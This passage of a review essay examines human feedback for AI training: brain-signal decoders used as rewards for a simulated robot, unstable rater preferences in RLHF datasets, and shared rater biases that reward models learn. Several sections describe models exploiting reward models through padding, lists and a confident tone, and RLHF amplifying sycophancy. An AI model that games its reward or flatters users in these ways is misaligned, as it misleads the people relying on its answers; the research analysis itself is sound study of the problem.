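In the two games, where the actions are separate options, the distance instead measured how unlikely each policy was to choose that action. If a policy would choose it with a probability of 50%, the distance is 0.69, the negative natural logarithm of 0.5, and at 10% it rises to 2.3.

Averaging the error over ten policies only partly avoids penalising an agent for taking a different good route. Suppose an obstacle is straight ahead, and five policies pass it on the left with an action of −1 while the other five pass it on the right with +1. An agent that chooses +1 has an error of 0 compared with five policies and 2 compared with the others, so its average error is 1. An agent that drives straight into the obstacle, with an action of 0, also has an average error of 1. Measuring the distance to the nearest policy instead would give 0 for the first agent and 1 for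 the second. Distance also differs from regret, because a small deviation near the edge of a table can reduce the return more than a large one in open space.

### Scores that depend on seeing the same people

To train the decoders, Santaniello and colleagues cut the recordings into windows of about five to seven seconds, with a new window starting every one or two seconds. They summarised each window with 48 numbers, such as the average and slope of the signal, and gave it the label of the action at its end. This timing makes decoding harder because a window just after the point of failure already has a bad label, although the blood flow has had almost no time to respond.

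The table shows F1 scores for a neural network decoder. F1 combines the share of the decoder's detections that are correct with the share of real cases it detects, and a perfect score is 1. Random guessing would score 0.50 with two categories and 0.33 with three. "Same people" means the decoder trained on other windows from the people it was tested on. "Tuned" means it trained on other people's data plus a fifth of the new person's data.

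| Task | Two categories: same people | New person | Tuned | Three categories: same people | New person | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, passive | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Robot, active | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Lunar Lander, passive | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Lunar Lander, active | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Flappy Bird, passive | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
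| Flappy Bird, active | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.51 |

The decoders did better than chance on people whose data they were trained on, but not on new people. Tuning raised the average score for two categories from 0.49 to 0.55, which is still close to chance. An agent would probably learn little from such a decoder. Poole and Lee describe a simulated navigation task in which EEG feedback generally helped when the decoder was more than 65% accurate, while decoders near 60% gave the worst results.

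When the decoders predicted the continuous error, the results for familiar people looked much stronger. R², the share of the variation that a model explains, averaged 0.77 for passive tasks and 0.81 for active ones. But for new people, R² was about 0.01 even in the most promising condition, and tuning with 30% of the person's data raised it only to 0.23.

Overlapping windows might explain part of this gap. Two six-second windows that start one second apart share five seconds of brain activity and usually have the same label or similar errors. If the researchers split the windows randomly between training and testing, almost every test window would overlap with a training window. A decoder could then score well by recognising a nearly identical stretch of signal, without learning how people generally react to mistakes. The paper reports that 60% of the data was used for training, but not whether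 overlapping windows were kept in the same set. The same problem could have inflated the scores after tuning.

The high R² values are also suspicious because a blood signal that lags by several seconds seems unlikely to predict the error of individual actions so well when it distinguishes good behaviour from bad only moderately well. The models could have achieved these values by matching test windows to overlapping training windows. In the early report, two of the best methods for predicting continuous error were random forests and nearest neighbours, and nearest neighbours works by finding the most similar training examples.

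This doesn't prove there was a leak, because brain signals differ between people and decoders of all kinds often fail on new people. Testing the decoder on whole attempts held out of training, from people whose other attempts were used to train it, would separate the two explanations.

### Feeding the decoder's output to a robot

In July 2026, Santaniello and colleagues published NEURO-LOOP, a follow-up framework that used these decoders to train a simulated robot. They used the robot recordings from 21 participants, each matched with the action the participant had seen or chosen. The training was offline, so no one watched the simulated robot as it learned.

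The robot's learning algorithm estimates action values and shifts the policy towards actions with higher values. It also stores past steps and returns to some more often than others, according to a priority score. The researchers tried using the decoder's output to change the reward for each step, the target for the action value, or the priority. All three methods used the same formula for the two- and three-category decoders:

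new value = (old value + c × μ) × β

Here c is the decoder's confidence in its prediction, μ is the typical value for actions in the predicted category, and β controls the overall scale. Suppose an action's target value is −10, and typical values are −5 for optimal actions and −20 for others. If c is 0.7 and β is 1, a prediction of "optimal" changes the target to −13.5, and a prediction of "not optimal" changes it to −24. The algorithm will therefore favour an action predicted to be optimal over an otherwise identical one predicted not to be.

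Changing the action values worked best, alone or combined with the other two methods. Changing the priorities gave a smaller but fairly consistent improvement, and changing the rewards made little or no difference. The brain data helped most when the researchers introduced it at the start of training, and made no difference once the robot succeeded more than about 20% of the time.

The researchers suggest that action values worked best because they influence the policy most directly. The size of the adjustment may also matter. In this kind of algorithm, the target for an action value is normally the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, so adding 2 to the reward has the same immediate effect as adding 2 to the target. But the formula scales each adjustment to the typical size of the quantity it changes. An action value sums the rewards of many steps, so its adjustments are probably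 larger, and the reward method may have failed because its adjustments were too small. If so, the result is weak evidence about whether brain signals can serve as rewards.

The fNIRS reward tested by Santaniello and colleagues did not improve on its baseline. They describe this result as consistent with the first study by Kim and colleagues, where the EEG reward did about as well as a hand-written one. That comparison is misleading, because the EEG reward also greatly outperformed training on task rewards alone.

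To check that the improvement came from the brain signal, the researchers randomly changed some of the decoder's predictions. As they added more noise, adjusting action values gave a smaller advantage over the baseline. The reward method had shown no advantage to begin with, and the noise did not affect it. This is good evidence that the accuracy of the predictions mattered.

But that accuracy need not have come from the brain signals. Every step in the passive recordings already had a label, and the researchers trained their decoders on all the available participants' data. They don't report whether they then used the decoders on recordings from the training set. If they did, a decoder could have partly memorised the labels and passed them on to the robot. A useful control would be to give the robot the labels directly, with enough random errors to match the decoder's accuracy. If the robot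 learned equally well, the brain signals would have contributed nothing beyond a noisy copy of labels the experimenters already had.

One result also suggests that part of the benefit came from the adjustment itself. At a noise level of 0.5, a two-category decoder's output is effectively random. Yet in the passive and pooled data, performance at that noise level fell only to the level of the three-category decoder, which still beat the baseline in most conditions in the passive data.

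### Two decoders with the same score

The researchers acknowledge that they assumed participants would judge the robot as a near-optimal policy would. They measured success by the task's own reward and the share of attempts in which the cube reached its goal. These measures can't test the assumption, because a robot could improve on both while moving in a way the participants disliked.

Suppose all ten policies move the arm at full speed to the right, written as (1, 0, 0) for the three directions of movement. A user who is nervous about the coffee prefers a gentler movement of (0.5, 0, 0). Its error is its distance from the policies' movement, which is 0.5. A full-speed movement that also swerves sideways, (1, 0.5, 0), gets the same error, although the user might hate it. If the decoder correctly detected the user's approval of the gentle movement, training would treat that output as a mistake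 and correct it.

Now suppose a decoder matches the labels 70% of the time. This could happen because it reads people's judgements, but noisily. If people agree with the labels 90% of the time and the decoder reads their judgement correctly 75% of the time, the two will match in

0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70

of cases. The second term covers cases where the person disagrees with the label and the decoder misreads the person, so the two mistakes cancel out.

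A decoder could get the same score by detecting how people's brains respond to jerky motion, whatever they think of it. The worst-case robot moved abruptly because of how the researchers had spoiled it. If jerkiness matches the bad label 75% of the time and the decoder detects jerkiness correctly 90% of the time, the match is again 70%. (Both calculations assume that the two kinds of mistake are independent.)

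If the arm glided smoothly over the owner's coffee, the first decoder would report disapproval 75% of the time, while the second would report approval 90% of the time. A closer match with the optimality labels wouldn't show the researchers which kind of decoder they had built. To find out, they would need cases where the person's opinion differs from what the movement alone would suggest, and a separate record of that opinion.

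### When participants control the robot

In the active tasks, the label compares the participant's own action with what the near-optimal policies would have done. Participants were not experts with the controller, so many of their actions counted as suboptimal. If someone overshoots the cube and immediately knows it was a mistake, the label agrees with their judgement. But someone who moves slowly on purpose gets a bad label even though they did what they wanted.

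Besides an evaluation of the agent, the decoder can also detect mental workload, which fNIRS is commonly used to measure. Participants reported a heavier workload in the active tasks in nearly every category of a standard questionnaire. Difficult moments are likely to require more effort and produce more errors, so a decoder could predict errors by detecting effort. In the passive tasks, by contrast, some participants said watching the games was boring, and people who stop paying attention may have no reaction to decode.

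The active recordings were also less useful for training robots, which learned fastest from the passive data. The passive data contained a roughly equal mix of optimal and suboptimal behaviour, while many of the active attempts were suboptimal and some never reached the goal. The continuous decoder had appeared very accurate for active tasks but gave the worst training results on them.

In principle, brain signals from someone controlling a robot could still be useful. Poole and Lee point out that people can't easily rate their own actions while demonstrating a task. If a decoder could detect when they were unhappy with what they had just done, a robot could copy the good parts of the demonstration and ignore the mistakes. But this would require labels for what participants intended, since a policy trained on the task's reward can't distinguish a deliberate detour from a slip.

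### Labels that come from the person

The simplest remedy is to ask people what they prefer and train the decoder on their answers. Poole and Lee describe an EEG experiment in which Luo and colleagues came close to this, using an approach based on the comparison method of Christiano and colleagues. Participants watched two clips of a simulated robot and silently decided which they preferred. The computer then picked one at random. If it picked the clip the participant did not prefer, the participant's brain should have produced an error potential, which would reveal the preference.

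Neither clip has to be objectively better for this to work, and a random choice gives people little reason to expect one clip over the other. A mismatch is therefore much more closely tied to preference than in an experiment where a robot misses its target. The brain may still have been responding to a difference from the answer the person had in mind, which could happen even if they barely cared about it. The program classified 67% of the responses correctly on average, and agents trained on these responses did slightly worse than agents trained on ordinary button presses. The researchers also reported collecting the brain responses faster than button presses, though Poole and Lee want to see that result replicated.

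Researchers could adapt this approach to fNIRS by asking people to rate each clip after watching it. Clips that people disagree about would be the most informative. A decoder that correctly predicts that one person likes a clip and another dislikes it can't be relying only on the robot's movements, because both people saw the same clip.

The person can also set a goal that the robot doesn't know. In a further experiment described by Poole and Lee, a robot had to learn which of its actions went with each hand gesture, and only the human trainer knew the correct pairs. The robot tried different actions and used error potentials to find the right ones. It succeeded when it did what the trainer had decided, although a trainer can treat a rule as correct without really preferring it. In a cursor experiment covered by both reviews, people watched a cursor move by itself and judged whether it was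 heading for a target. The agent became less likely to repeat a movement that produced an error potential. This shows that people can guide an agent without pressing anything, but it doesn't show that the agent can discover what they want, because the target on the screen determined the correct direction.

Facial expressions raise the same question about labels. In the EMPATHIC framework, as Santaniello and colleagues describe it, a program decodes expressions and gestures into statistics about the task, then uses these to update the agent's policy. Experimenters can make such labels more meaningful by paying observers according to the agent's score, which gives them a reason to be pleased when it does well, but the label is still the score. In the coin-collecting game studied by McKee and colleagues, people who earned money for every point still cared about how warm their partner seemed.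 If a decoder were trained on points, a smile at a considerate but low-scoring agent would be treated as an error.

### Learning without labels

In *interaction-grounded learning*, a learner tries to work out what a person's reactions mean without labelled examples. It sees a situation, takes an action and observes a reaction, but nobody tells it whether the action was right. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback* (Xie, Saran and colleagues) adapts the method to brain signals, which mix a person's perception of an action with their judgement of it.

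In their example, a person imagines the number 7, 8 or 9. A computer reads the brain activity, displays its guess and then records the person's reaction, which includes both the sight of the number and the recognition that it is right or wrong. To tell the two apart, the computer analyses the trials for each displayed number separately. The person saw the same thing on every trial that displayed a 7, so that part of the reaction stays roughly constant. The main difference between those trials is whether the person had been thinking of 7.

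The learner then looks for two functions. The first, f, estimates from the activity during imagination whether 7 is the right guess. The second, ψ, estimates the same thing from the reaction. Training makes the two agree more often than chance would allow, by maximising their covariance:

average of (f × ψ) − (average of f) × (average of ψ)

If people think of each number equally often and both functions give 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one, this comes to 1/3 − 1/9, or about 0.22. If the functions are unrelated, it is 0. Reversing both functions, so that 1 means wrong and 0 means right, also gives 0.22, which means the learner can separate two kinds of reaction without knowing which is approval.

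To resolve this, Xie and colleagues use the extra fact that a random guess among three numbers is right only a third of the time. If the learner finds that two-thirds of its random guesses get the "good" reaction, it has the meanings backwards and should swap them. So the method doesn't need a label for each reaction, but it needs to know in advance that some way of behaving is mostly good or mostly bad to the person.

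The researchers tested the method on simulated brain scans based on real human data. It chose the right number 89% of the time with 1% noise, 77% with 5% and 64% with 10%. An earlier version, which assumed that the reaction contained no information about the action, stayed at chance, about 33%.

The method depends on the strong assumption that, once the learner knows which action it took and whether the person considered it right, the situation provides no further information about the person's reaction. This may be reasonable for imagined numbers, but it could easily fail on the desk. If the owner tenses up whenever the cup is full, whatever the arm does, the learner may mistake that tension for a judgement of the action. Surprise causes a similar problem when it depends on both the situation and the action, because the learner cannot distinguish an unexpected move from an unwelcome one.

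The method also needs a lot of data. In tests on 271 classification tasks, where the feedback contained the action and whether it was right, it averaged 36% accuracy, compared with 58% for a learner that saw the true rewards. On the 83 largest tasks, each with at least 70,000 examples, it reached 50%, again compared with 58%. The data required for the paper's guarantee grows with the cube of the number of possible actions, so doubling the actions could require eight times as many reactions. A robot arm that can move at any speed in any direction would need its actions grouped first, and a coarse grouping might put the gentle movement the owner likes in the same category as the fast one.

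## Whether raters hold a stable preference to report

A preference label is meaningful only if the rater has a preference. The owner of the desk probably has one about the coffee. A contractor who compares hundreds of clips of a stranger's robot arm may have no preference in most comparisons, but will usually pick a clip anyway. Survey researchers have studied this problem since the 1960s, and Ghafouri and colleagues apply this research to RLHF.

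### Three ways to answer without a settled preference

Some raters have no opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that, on several political issues, people's answers to the same question months apart were only weakly related. Many of them seemed to have no attitude to report. Survey researchers call such an answer a *non-attitude*. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and the pattern of answers changes a lot when a survey adds a "don't know" option. The test for a non-attitude is to show the same item again later. A rater who picks at random between two clips will repeat the earlier choice only about half the time. (A rater who always picks the clip on the left would pass, so researchers also swap the order.)

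Other raters form an opinion when someone asks for it. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often have no complete ranking to consult, so they build a judgement from whatever seems relevant at the time. Lichtenstein and Slovic had shown one result of this in 1971, *preference reversals*, in which people choose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they turned down. The owner's ratings could reverse in a similar way. Seeing the two routes side by side might draw the owner's attention to the coffee, so the owner picks the detour. When scoring each clip separately, the owner might think mainly about speed and give the straight route more points. Researchers can test for this by asking the same question in different words or in another format. Repeating the question unchanged may not reveal the problem, because the same cues can produce the same judgement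 twice.

Raters can also hold firm opinions but interpret the question differently. Suppose one rater always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and another takes it to mean "emotionally supportive". Both compare two answers to a student who has failed an exam, one offering a revision plan and the other comfort. The raters will disagree every time, but each will make the same choice a week later, with the answers in the opposite order, or with "is helpful" reworded as "assists the user". Consistency tests miss this difference in interpretation because they compare each rater's choices only with that rater's other choices. To find it, researchers have to interview raters about what they understood, or check statistically whether groups of raters respond to particular items differently.

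| Rater's situation | Same item again | Same item reworded |
|---|---|---|
| No opinion | Answer often changes | Answer often changes |
| Opinion formed on the spot | Answer may stay the same | Answer often changes |
| Firm opinion, but a different reading of the word | Answer stays the same | Answer stays the same |

How reliable preference labels look can depend heavily on the criterion used to check them. *Helpful or Safe?* rescored 500 pairs of answers from UltraFeedback, a dataset with labels made by AI. Two general-purpose reward models agreed with 73% and 75% of the labels, but a scorer trained on safety agreed with only 45%, which is worse than chance. No people were involved, so this doesn't show how raters interpret the word "better".

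### Looking for inconsistency in existing data

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable ratings in two datasets, PRISM, where people scored chatbot answers, and PluriHarms, where people scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They used a language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers, then paired prompts that the same person had rated and whose numbers were similar. On a similarity measure with a maximum of 1, they required at least 0.9 for PRISM and 0.7 for PluriHarms, where nobody had rated an identical prompt twice. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the person's two scores differed by 15 points or more, roughly one standard deviation of the shifts in a rater's scores.

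| Dataset | Inconsistent pairs | Typical rater's own rate |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 136 of 683 (20%) | 56% |
| PluriHarms | 240 of 673 (36%) | 37% |

These figures probably overstate how unstable people's views are. The 673 PluriHarms observations come from seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in four of those pairs, one prompt was more harmful than the other. For example, a request for pupils' personal details is more invasive than a question about how a school records grades. By their detailed classification, 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" observations came from people who had scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher, as they should have.

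The three pairs that the researchers considered equivalent are a fairer test. In 29% of the observations for these pairs, the two scores differed by more than 15 points, and in 17% they differed by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a similar request worded differently. Even this pair may not be equivalent, since one version mentioned rapidly increasing reactivity and the other mentioned maximising power output. Raters gave the two versions average scores of 80 and 65, so many may have thought that one was more dangerous. For two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs, only 5% of people gave scores more than 30 points apart.

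The main difficulty in PRISM is that similar prompts can receive different answers. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs involved the same answer. In the rest, the scores may differ because one answer was better. PRISM's appendix reports a much larger count, of 43,933 pairs at the same 0.9 threshold, with an inconsistency rate of 55%. PRISM does not explain why the two counts differ. In the larger count, the rate stays between 54% and 55% whether the prompts are loosely similar or identical. If unstable opinions about equivalent content were the main cause, the rate should fall as the prompts become more alike. Differences between the answers are a likelier explanation.

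### A greeting worth 10, 50 and 100

The best evidence from PRISM is 44 cases in which one person gave the same answer, from the same model to the same prompt, scores at least 15 points apart. The average gap was 35 points. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases into four categories.

| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | One person gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 as a reply to "Hello" |
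| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | An answer that merely repeated the prompt got 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | An answer agreeing with a remark about insurrection got 63 and 85 |

The researchers assigned the categories by judgement, partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They classified all 18 cases of small talk as non-attitudes, and took the strong link between content and category as evidence that the categories are meaningful. But they had defined a non-attitude largely as an inconsistent rating of content that gives no basis for a preference, so the link was almost guaranteed.

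The person who scored the greeting may also have had an opinion each time. PRISM shows people answers from several models at once, so a plain greeting might deserve 10 beside a warmer one and 100 beside a broken one. The score would then be relative to the other answers on the screen, which is still a problem if a program treats it as a fixed measure of quality.

The 44 cases can't show how common instability is, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent and didn't report how many repeated items got similar scores. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested this more directly. Participants compared two chatbot answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer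 in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The figure was 74% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". These comparisons should have been relatively easy, because the researchers had picked pairs with substantial differences and people were judging answers to their own questions. But ten people are too few for a precise estimate.

A repeat rate of 68% could come from a rater with a weak preference on every pair or from one with no preference on most pairs. If we ignore ties, a rater who leans 80–20 towards one answer in every pair would repeat their choice 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. So would a rater who has a completely settled preference on 36% of the pairs and chooses at random on the rest, because 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 68%. Telling these raters apart requires repeating each pair more than once.

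People can be much more consistent when the question is narrower. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged how similar two answers were on a five-point scale, then saw some pairs again after a substantial delay and in reverse order. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original. That is a lenient standard, and the raters were judging similarity rather than preference, but the result suggests that carelessness alone doesn't explain unstable preference ratings.

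*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) warns that retests take time and money, and that longer sessions make people more tired, distracted and careless. A rater with a stable preference can therefore fail a retest. But Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 labelling project would add only $250.

### When inconsistent raters are more lenient

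Ghafouri and colleagues argue that unstable answers in PluriHarms push labels in one direction, whereas purely random answers would only make them noisier. Since the dataset has no repeated prompts, they grouped prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy, and calculated how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation expected in a random selection of the same person's ratings. A ratio well below 1 means that the person rates prompts on the same theme similarly, and a ratio near 1 means that the theme makes no difference.

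People with below-median ratios rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful, on average, than people with above-median ratios. But people with stable preferences can also have high ratios. Suppose someone rates five prompts about self-harm, ranging from a request for safety advice to a request for dangerous instructions, at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. If their other ratings are equally spread out, their ratio is about 1, even if they would give the same scores next month. Someone who rates everything about self-harm between 80 and 95 would probably get a low ratio. The 13-point gap may therefore partly reflect a difference between people who condemn whole topics and people who judge each request on its details.

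The researchers then simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five raters for each prompt and taking the majority verdict, counting a score above 50 as "harmful". They report that removing the more inconsistent raters flipped the verdict for 18.6% of prompts, but the figure appears to be lower in their appendix. There, compared with panels drawn from everyone, verdicts flipped for 17 of the 150 PluriHarms prompts (about 11%) when only the more consistent half of raters took part, and for 11 when only the less consistent half did. The two counts have to be added together to reach roughly 18.6%. The researchers also give no figure for removing half the raters at random, which would flip some close verdicts too.

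If filtering out some raters flipped a verdict, that would not show that the remaining raters were right. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model on the filtered ratings, and they say it is an open question whether doing so would improve the model. They also found that age, education, politics and other traits predicted almost none of a person's inconsistency, so developers couldn't screen for it by choosing raters with particular traits.

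### Whether averaging is enough

Many researchers would treat all this as ordinary noise. If raters with no opinion choose at random, their votes split evenly, and with enough labels the choices of people who do have a preference decide the result. Developers can also model some raters as less reliable than others. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats differences between raters as a problem of modelling and experimental design, in which a program can choose the most informative comparisons and the most informative people to ask.

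Average preferences can be reproducible. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected preferences about advertisements in chatbot answers, repeatedly split the labels into random halves, and estimated people's overall preferences from each half. The reliability between the halves was about 0.97, where 1 is perfect.

A reproducible average can still mislead if people without an opinion tend to choose the same answer for an irrelevant reason. Suppose 100 people compare two answers, and only 30 have a real preference, with 20 for A and 10 for B. Of the other 70, 42 pick B because it is longer and 28 pick A. B wins by 52 to 48, although people with a real preference favour A by two to one. Collecting more labels would increase confidence in the wrong result, and random halves of a large sample would agree on it.

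A richer noise model could correct for this if it could separate out the irrelevant part of the pattern. In reply to the noise-model view, Ghafouri and colleagues argue that different failures need different remedies, so developers should discard non-attitudes, improve the question when people construct their answers, and keep real disagreements. They accept that picking A in 75% of contexts can reflect a weak preference worth learning. But a single label per item isn't enough to distinguish such a preference from a response to the wording. Statistical models would therefore still need data from repeated and reworded items, so the two positions are more compatible than they first appear.

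The harm done by bad labels seems to depend on which comparisons they affect, not just on how many there are. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on comparisons after deliberately reversing some of the labels. Reversing 10% at random lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. With 30% reversed at random, the smaller of two models still predicted more than 61% of choices correctly. But when Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the closest scores, the models learned almost nothing useful. This was a harsher test than real indecision, since undecided people would reverse only about half of the close pairs.

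Wu also tested how firmly people hold their choices. Fifty participants repeatedly picked the better of two chatbot answers. Four times, the next page presented the rejected answer as their choice and asked them to justify it. Participants failed to report the switch 91% of the time, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected answer. This shows that people can defend a choice they didn't make, but not that their original choice was meaningless. They may have forgotten two unfamiliar texts, or noticed the switch and said nothing. In ordinary labelling, the program would have stored the original choice, so the switch would not have corrupted any labels.

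### How much the instructions leave to the rater

Giving raters written principles may not make them more consistent, because principles can conflict and someone has to decide what they mean in each case. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) describes every label as a small act of interpretation, like a judge applying a law. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025), Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues measured how much room for interpretation this leaves in two public datasets of human comparisons: the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF, and PKU-SafeRLHF from Peking University. Anthropic had largely let its raters use their own intuitions about what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

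Buyl and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o judge which answer in each pair better satisfied each of 21 principles from an earlier project, such as being helpful and rejecting cruelty. In 15–20% of pairs, at least two principles favoured different answers, so a rater had to decide which mattered more. In those cases, the human labels in HH-RLHF most often matched the principles of rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. They least often matched those of being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech, though no principle matched the label every time.

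Even where at least one principle favoured an answer and none opposed it, human raters chose the other answer 28.9% of the time in HH-RLHF. In PKU-SafeRLHF they did so 14% of the time when judging safety or overall quality, and 20% when judging helpfulness. These choices were not necessarily arbitrary, as Buyl and colleagues call them, because the raters had not been given this list of principles and may have cared about something it leaves out. GPT-4o may also have misjudged which answer the principles favoured. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 went against GPT-4o's consensus in 9% and 16%, respectively, of the HH-RLHF cases where they had a preference. The human figure therefore mixes carelessness, other values and disagreement with GPT-4o in unknown proportions.

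Tighter instructions would reduce this freedom, but they would also change what the label measures. In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) compare RLHF to a survey, because it collects and combines people's judgements, and to content moderation, because it determines what a system may produce. In a critical reading of OpenAI's public documents since 2017, they argue that developers tell raters in advance how to interpret good behaviour, then filter out or merge the raters' disagreements. They find current practice weak by the standards of survey research, both on whether the questions measure what they are supposed to and on which population the raters represent.

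If a company defines "helpful" in detail, its raters may agree more often, but their labels will describe how well an answer fits the company's definition. That is appropriate if the raters are standing in for the designers, one of the roles Coyne distinguishes, but it is a poor way to find out what the raters themselves want. Filtering out disagreements also removes evidence about whether raters had no opinion, understood the question differently or held conflicting values. Outsiders can rarely check which of these happened. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), OpenAI publishes a specification of how its models should behave, but not exactly how that specification translates into data collection.

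## What raters of language-model answers systematically over-reward

Collecting more labels averages out raters' unrelated mistakes, but not a bias that most of them share. The reward model learns that bias, and training then reinforces answers that exploit it. A bias too slight to notice in any one comparison can therefore affect all of the language model's answers.

Suppose a reward model scores answers perfectly except that it adds 0.1 points for every sentence. It then scores an eight-sentence answer 0.3 points higher than an equally good five-sentence one. Under the logistic formula, a reward model would learn this gap from raters who pick the longer answer 57% of the time.

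The trained model will pick it far more often than that. Developers usually train a model to maximise its reward minus a penalty, weighted by a number β, for drifting away from how it wrote before. The best policy under this rule takes each answer's original probability and multiplies it by

exp(reward / β)

before rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. If β is 0.1 and the model was originally equally likely to write either answer, the longer one becomes about 20 times as likely as the shorter one, so the model writes it 95% of the time. It may also go beyond anything the raters saw. Thirty sentences of padding earn 3 points, which could outweigh a serious factual error. If raters had no such lean and simply pressed the wrong button 10% of the time, the two answers would still have scored the same, and training would have had no reason to favour either.

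*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses when RLHF increases *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user too much. According to the summary in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), whether agreement increases or decreases depends on its covariance with the learned reward across the answers the model gave before training. Roughly, agreement becomes more common if agreeing answers score higher on average than the others. This can happen even if raters don't like agreement itself. For example, if a model's most agreeable answers are also its most thorough, rewarding thoroughness will increase agreement too.

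A rater's tendency to favour some feature of an answer is a mistake if the rater would reject it on reflection. If a rater picks a longer answer because they want the detail, the model should learn that preference. But a rater who picks it because it looks thorough, and would change their mind on noticing that half of it is repetition, has made an error by their own standards. The label is the same in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers can change one feature of an answer while keeping the rest constant, or point out what the rater missed and ask again.

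### Length and lists

The length bias in raw labels can be tiny. In the data used by *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of about three words. But *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier research in which RLHF greatly amplified a slight length bias.

Averages can't show whether raters liked the length or the extra content. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) separated the two by having a language model exaggerate one feature of an answer at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. The model then rewrote each exaggerated answer back to a plain one, so both versions had been rewritten and differed mainly in that feature. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the researchers compared the majority choice with the scores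 of four reward models.

The reward models scored the list above the prose 89.5% of the time, and people disagreed in only about 15% of pairs. Since the content was nearly the same, this looks like a real preference for lists, at least for the short questions in the study. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's more than half the time. The reward models scored padded answers above concise ones in 60% of pairs, and people again disagreed substantially. Averaged over the five features, having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with those of one strong reward model.

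Some of what looks like rater bias may therefore arise when the reward model generalises from the labels. In a sample of the data used to train these reward models, when only one of two answers contained jargon, people had chosen that answer 54% of the time. That could easily happen because experts wrote some of the better answers. A reward model that can't detect expertise directly may rely on technical vocabulary instead, and then give high scores to answers that have the vocabulary without the expertise.

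The gap between preference and quality matters more in medicine. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that clinical answers that won comparisons were systematically longer than those that lost, and that answers with higher preference scores tended to do worse on safety-critical criteria. Raters who wanted safe advice would presumably regard many of their choices as mistakes, but confirming this would require showing them the safety assessment and letting them choose again.

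Newer reward models have partly reversed the length bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, where a longer answer can be just as correct. They compared a wrong answer of about 184 words with a correct one of about 171, and then with a padded correct one of about 477. The oldest model picked the correct answer far more often when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove length bias, picked it less often when it was padded, and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

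Correcting a reward model's length bias can also make it worse at recognising when people prefer a longer answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work in which two methods of correcting for length lowered the reward model's overall accuracy and more than doubled its failures on questions where raters favoured the longer answer. The paper itself argues that correcting one bias redirects training towards others. If a reward model relies on length, lists and a confident tone as signs of quality, and a developer penalises only length, the language model can still earn undeserved reward by using lists and a confident tone.

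### A confident tone

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) studied tone by adding instructions for a model to answer cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or with authority. Raters couldn't see these instructions. One group of crowdworkers checked the answers for specific errors, another rated their overall quality, and a third rated their assertiveness. The researchers then carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

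Crowdworkers missed some factual errors in all kinds of answer, but they missed more when the tone was assertive. The researchers found fewer factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, probably because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims, but the crowdworkers thought cautious answers contained more.

This is the clearest case of an error by the raters' own standard, because the crowdworkers were trying to find false statements, and the tone made them worse at it. The evidence is limited because the researchers' own checks served as the expert standard, and because they excluded answers in which the model refused to help, which the cautious instruction had raised from 3.5% to 24%.

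Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality ratings, but it is unclear whether a confident tone raised the ratings or good answers tended to sound more confident. In a separate experiment with 900 answers, refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating most, while factual errors lowered it much less. The quality raters may have noticed the errors and not minded them, which would be a real, if odd, preference. More likely they didn't check, since a false date is harder to spot than a refusal. Different people marked the errors and rated the quality, so the study can't distinguish between these explanations. Pointing out each error to the quality raters and asking them to rate the answer again would show which is right.

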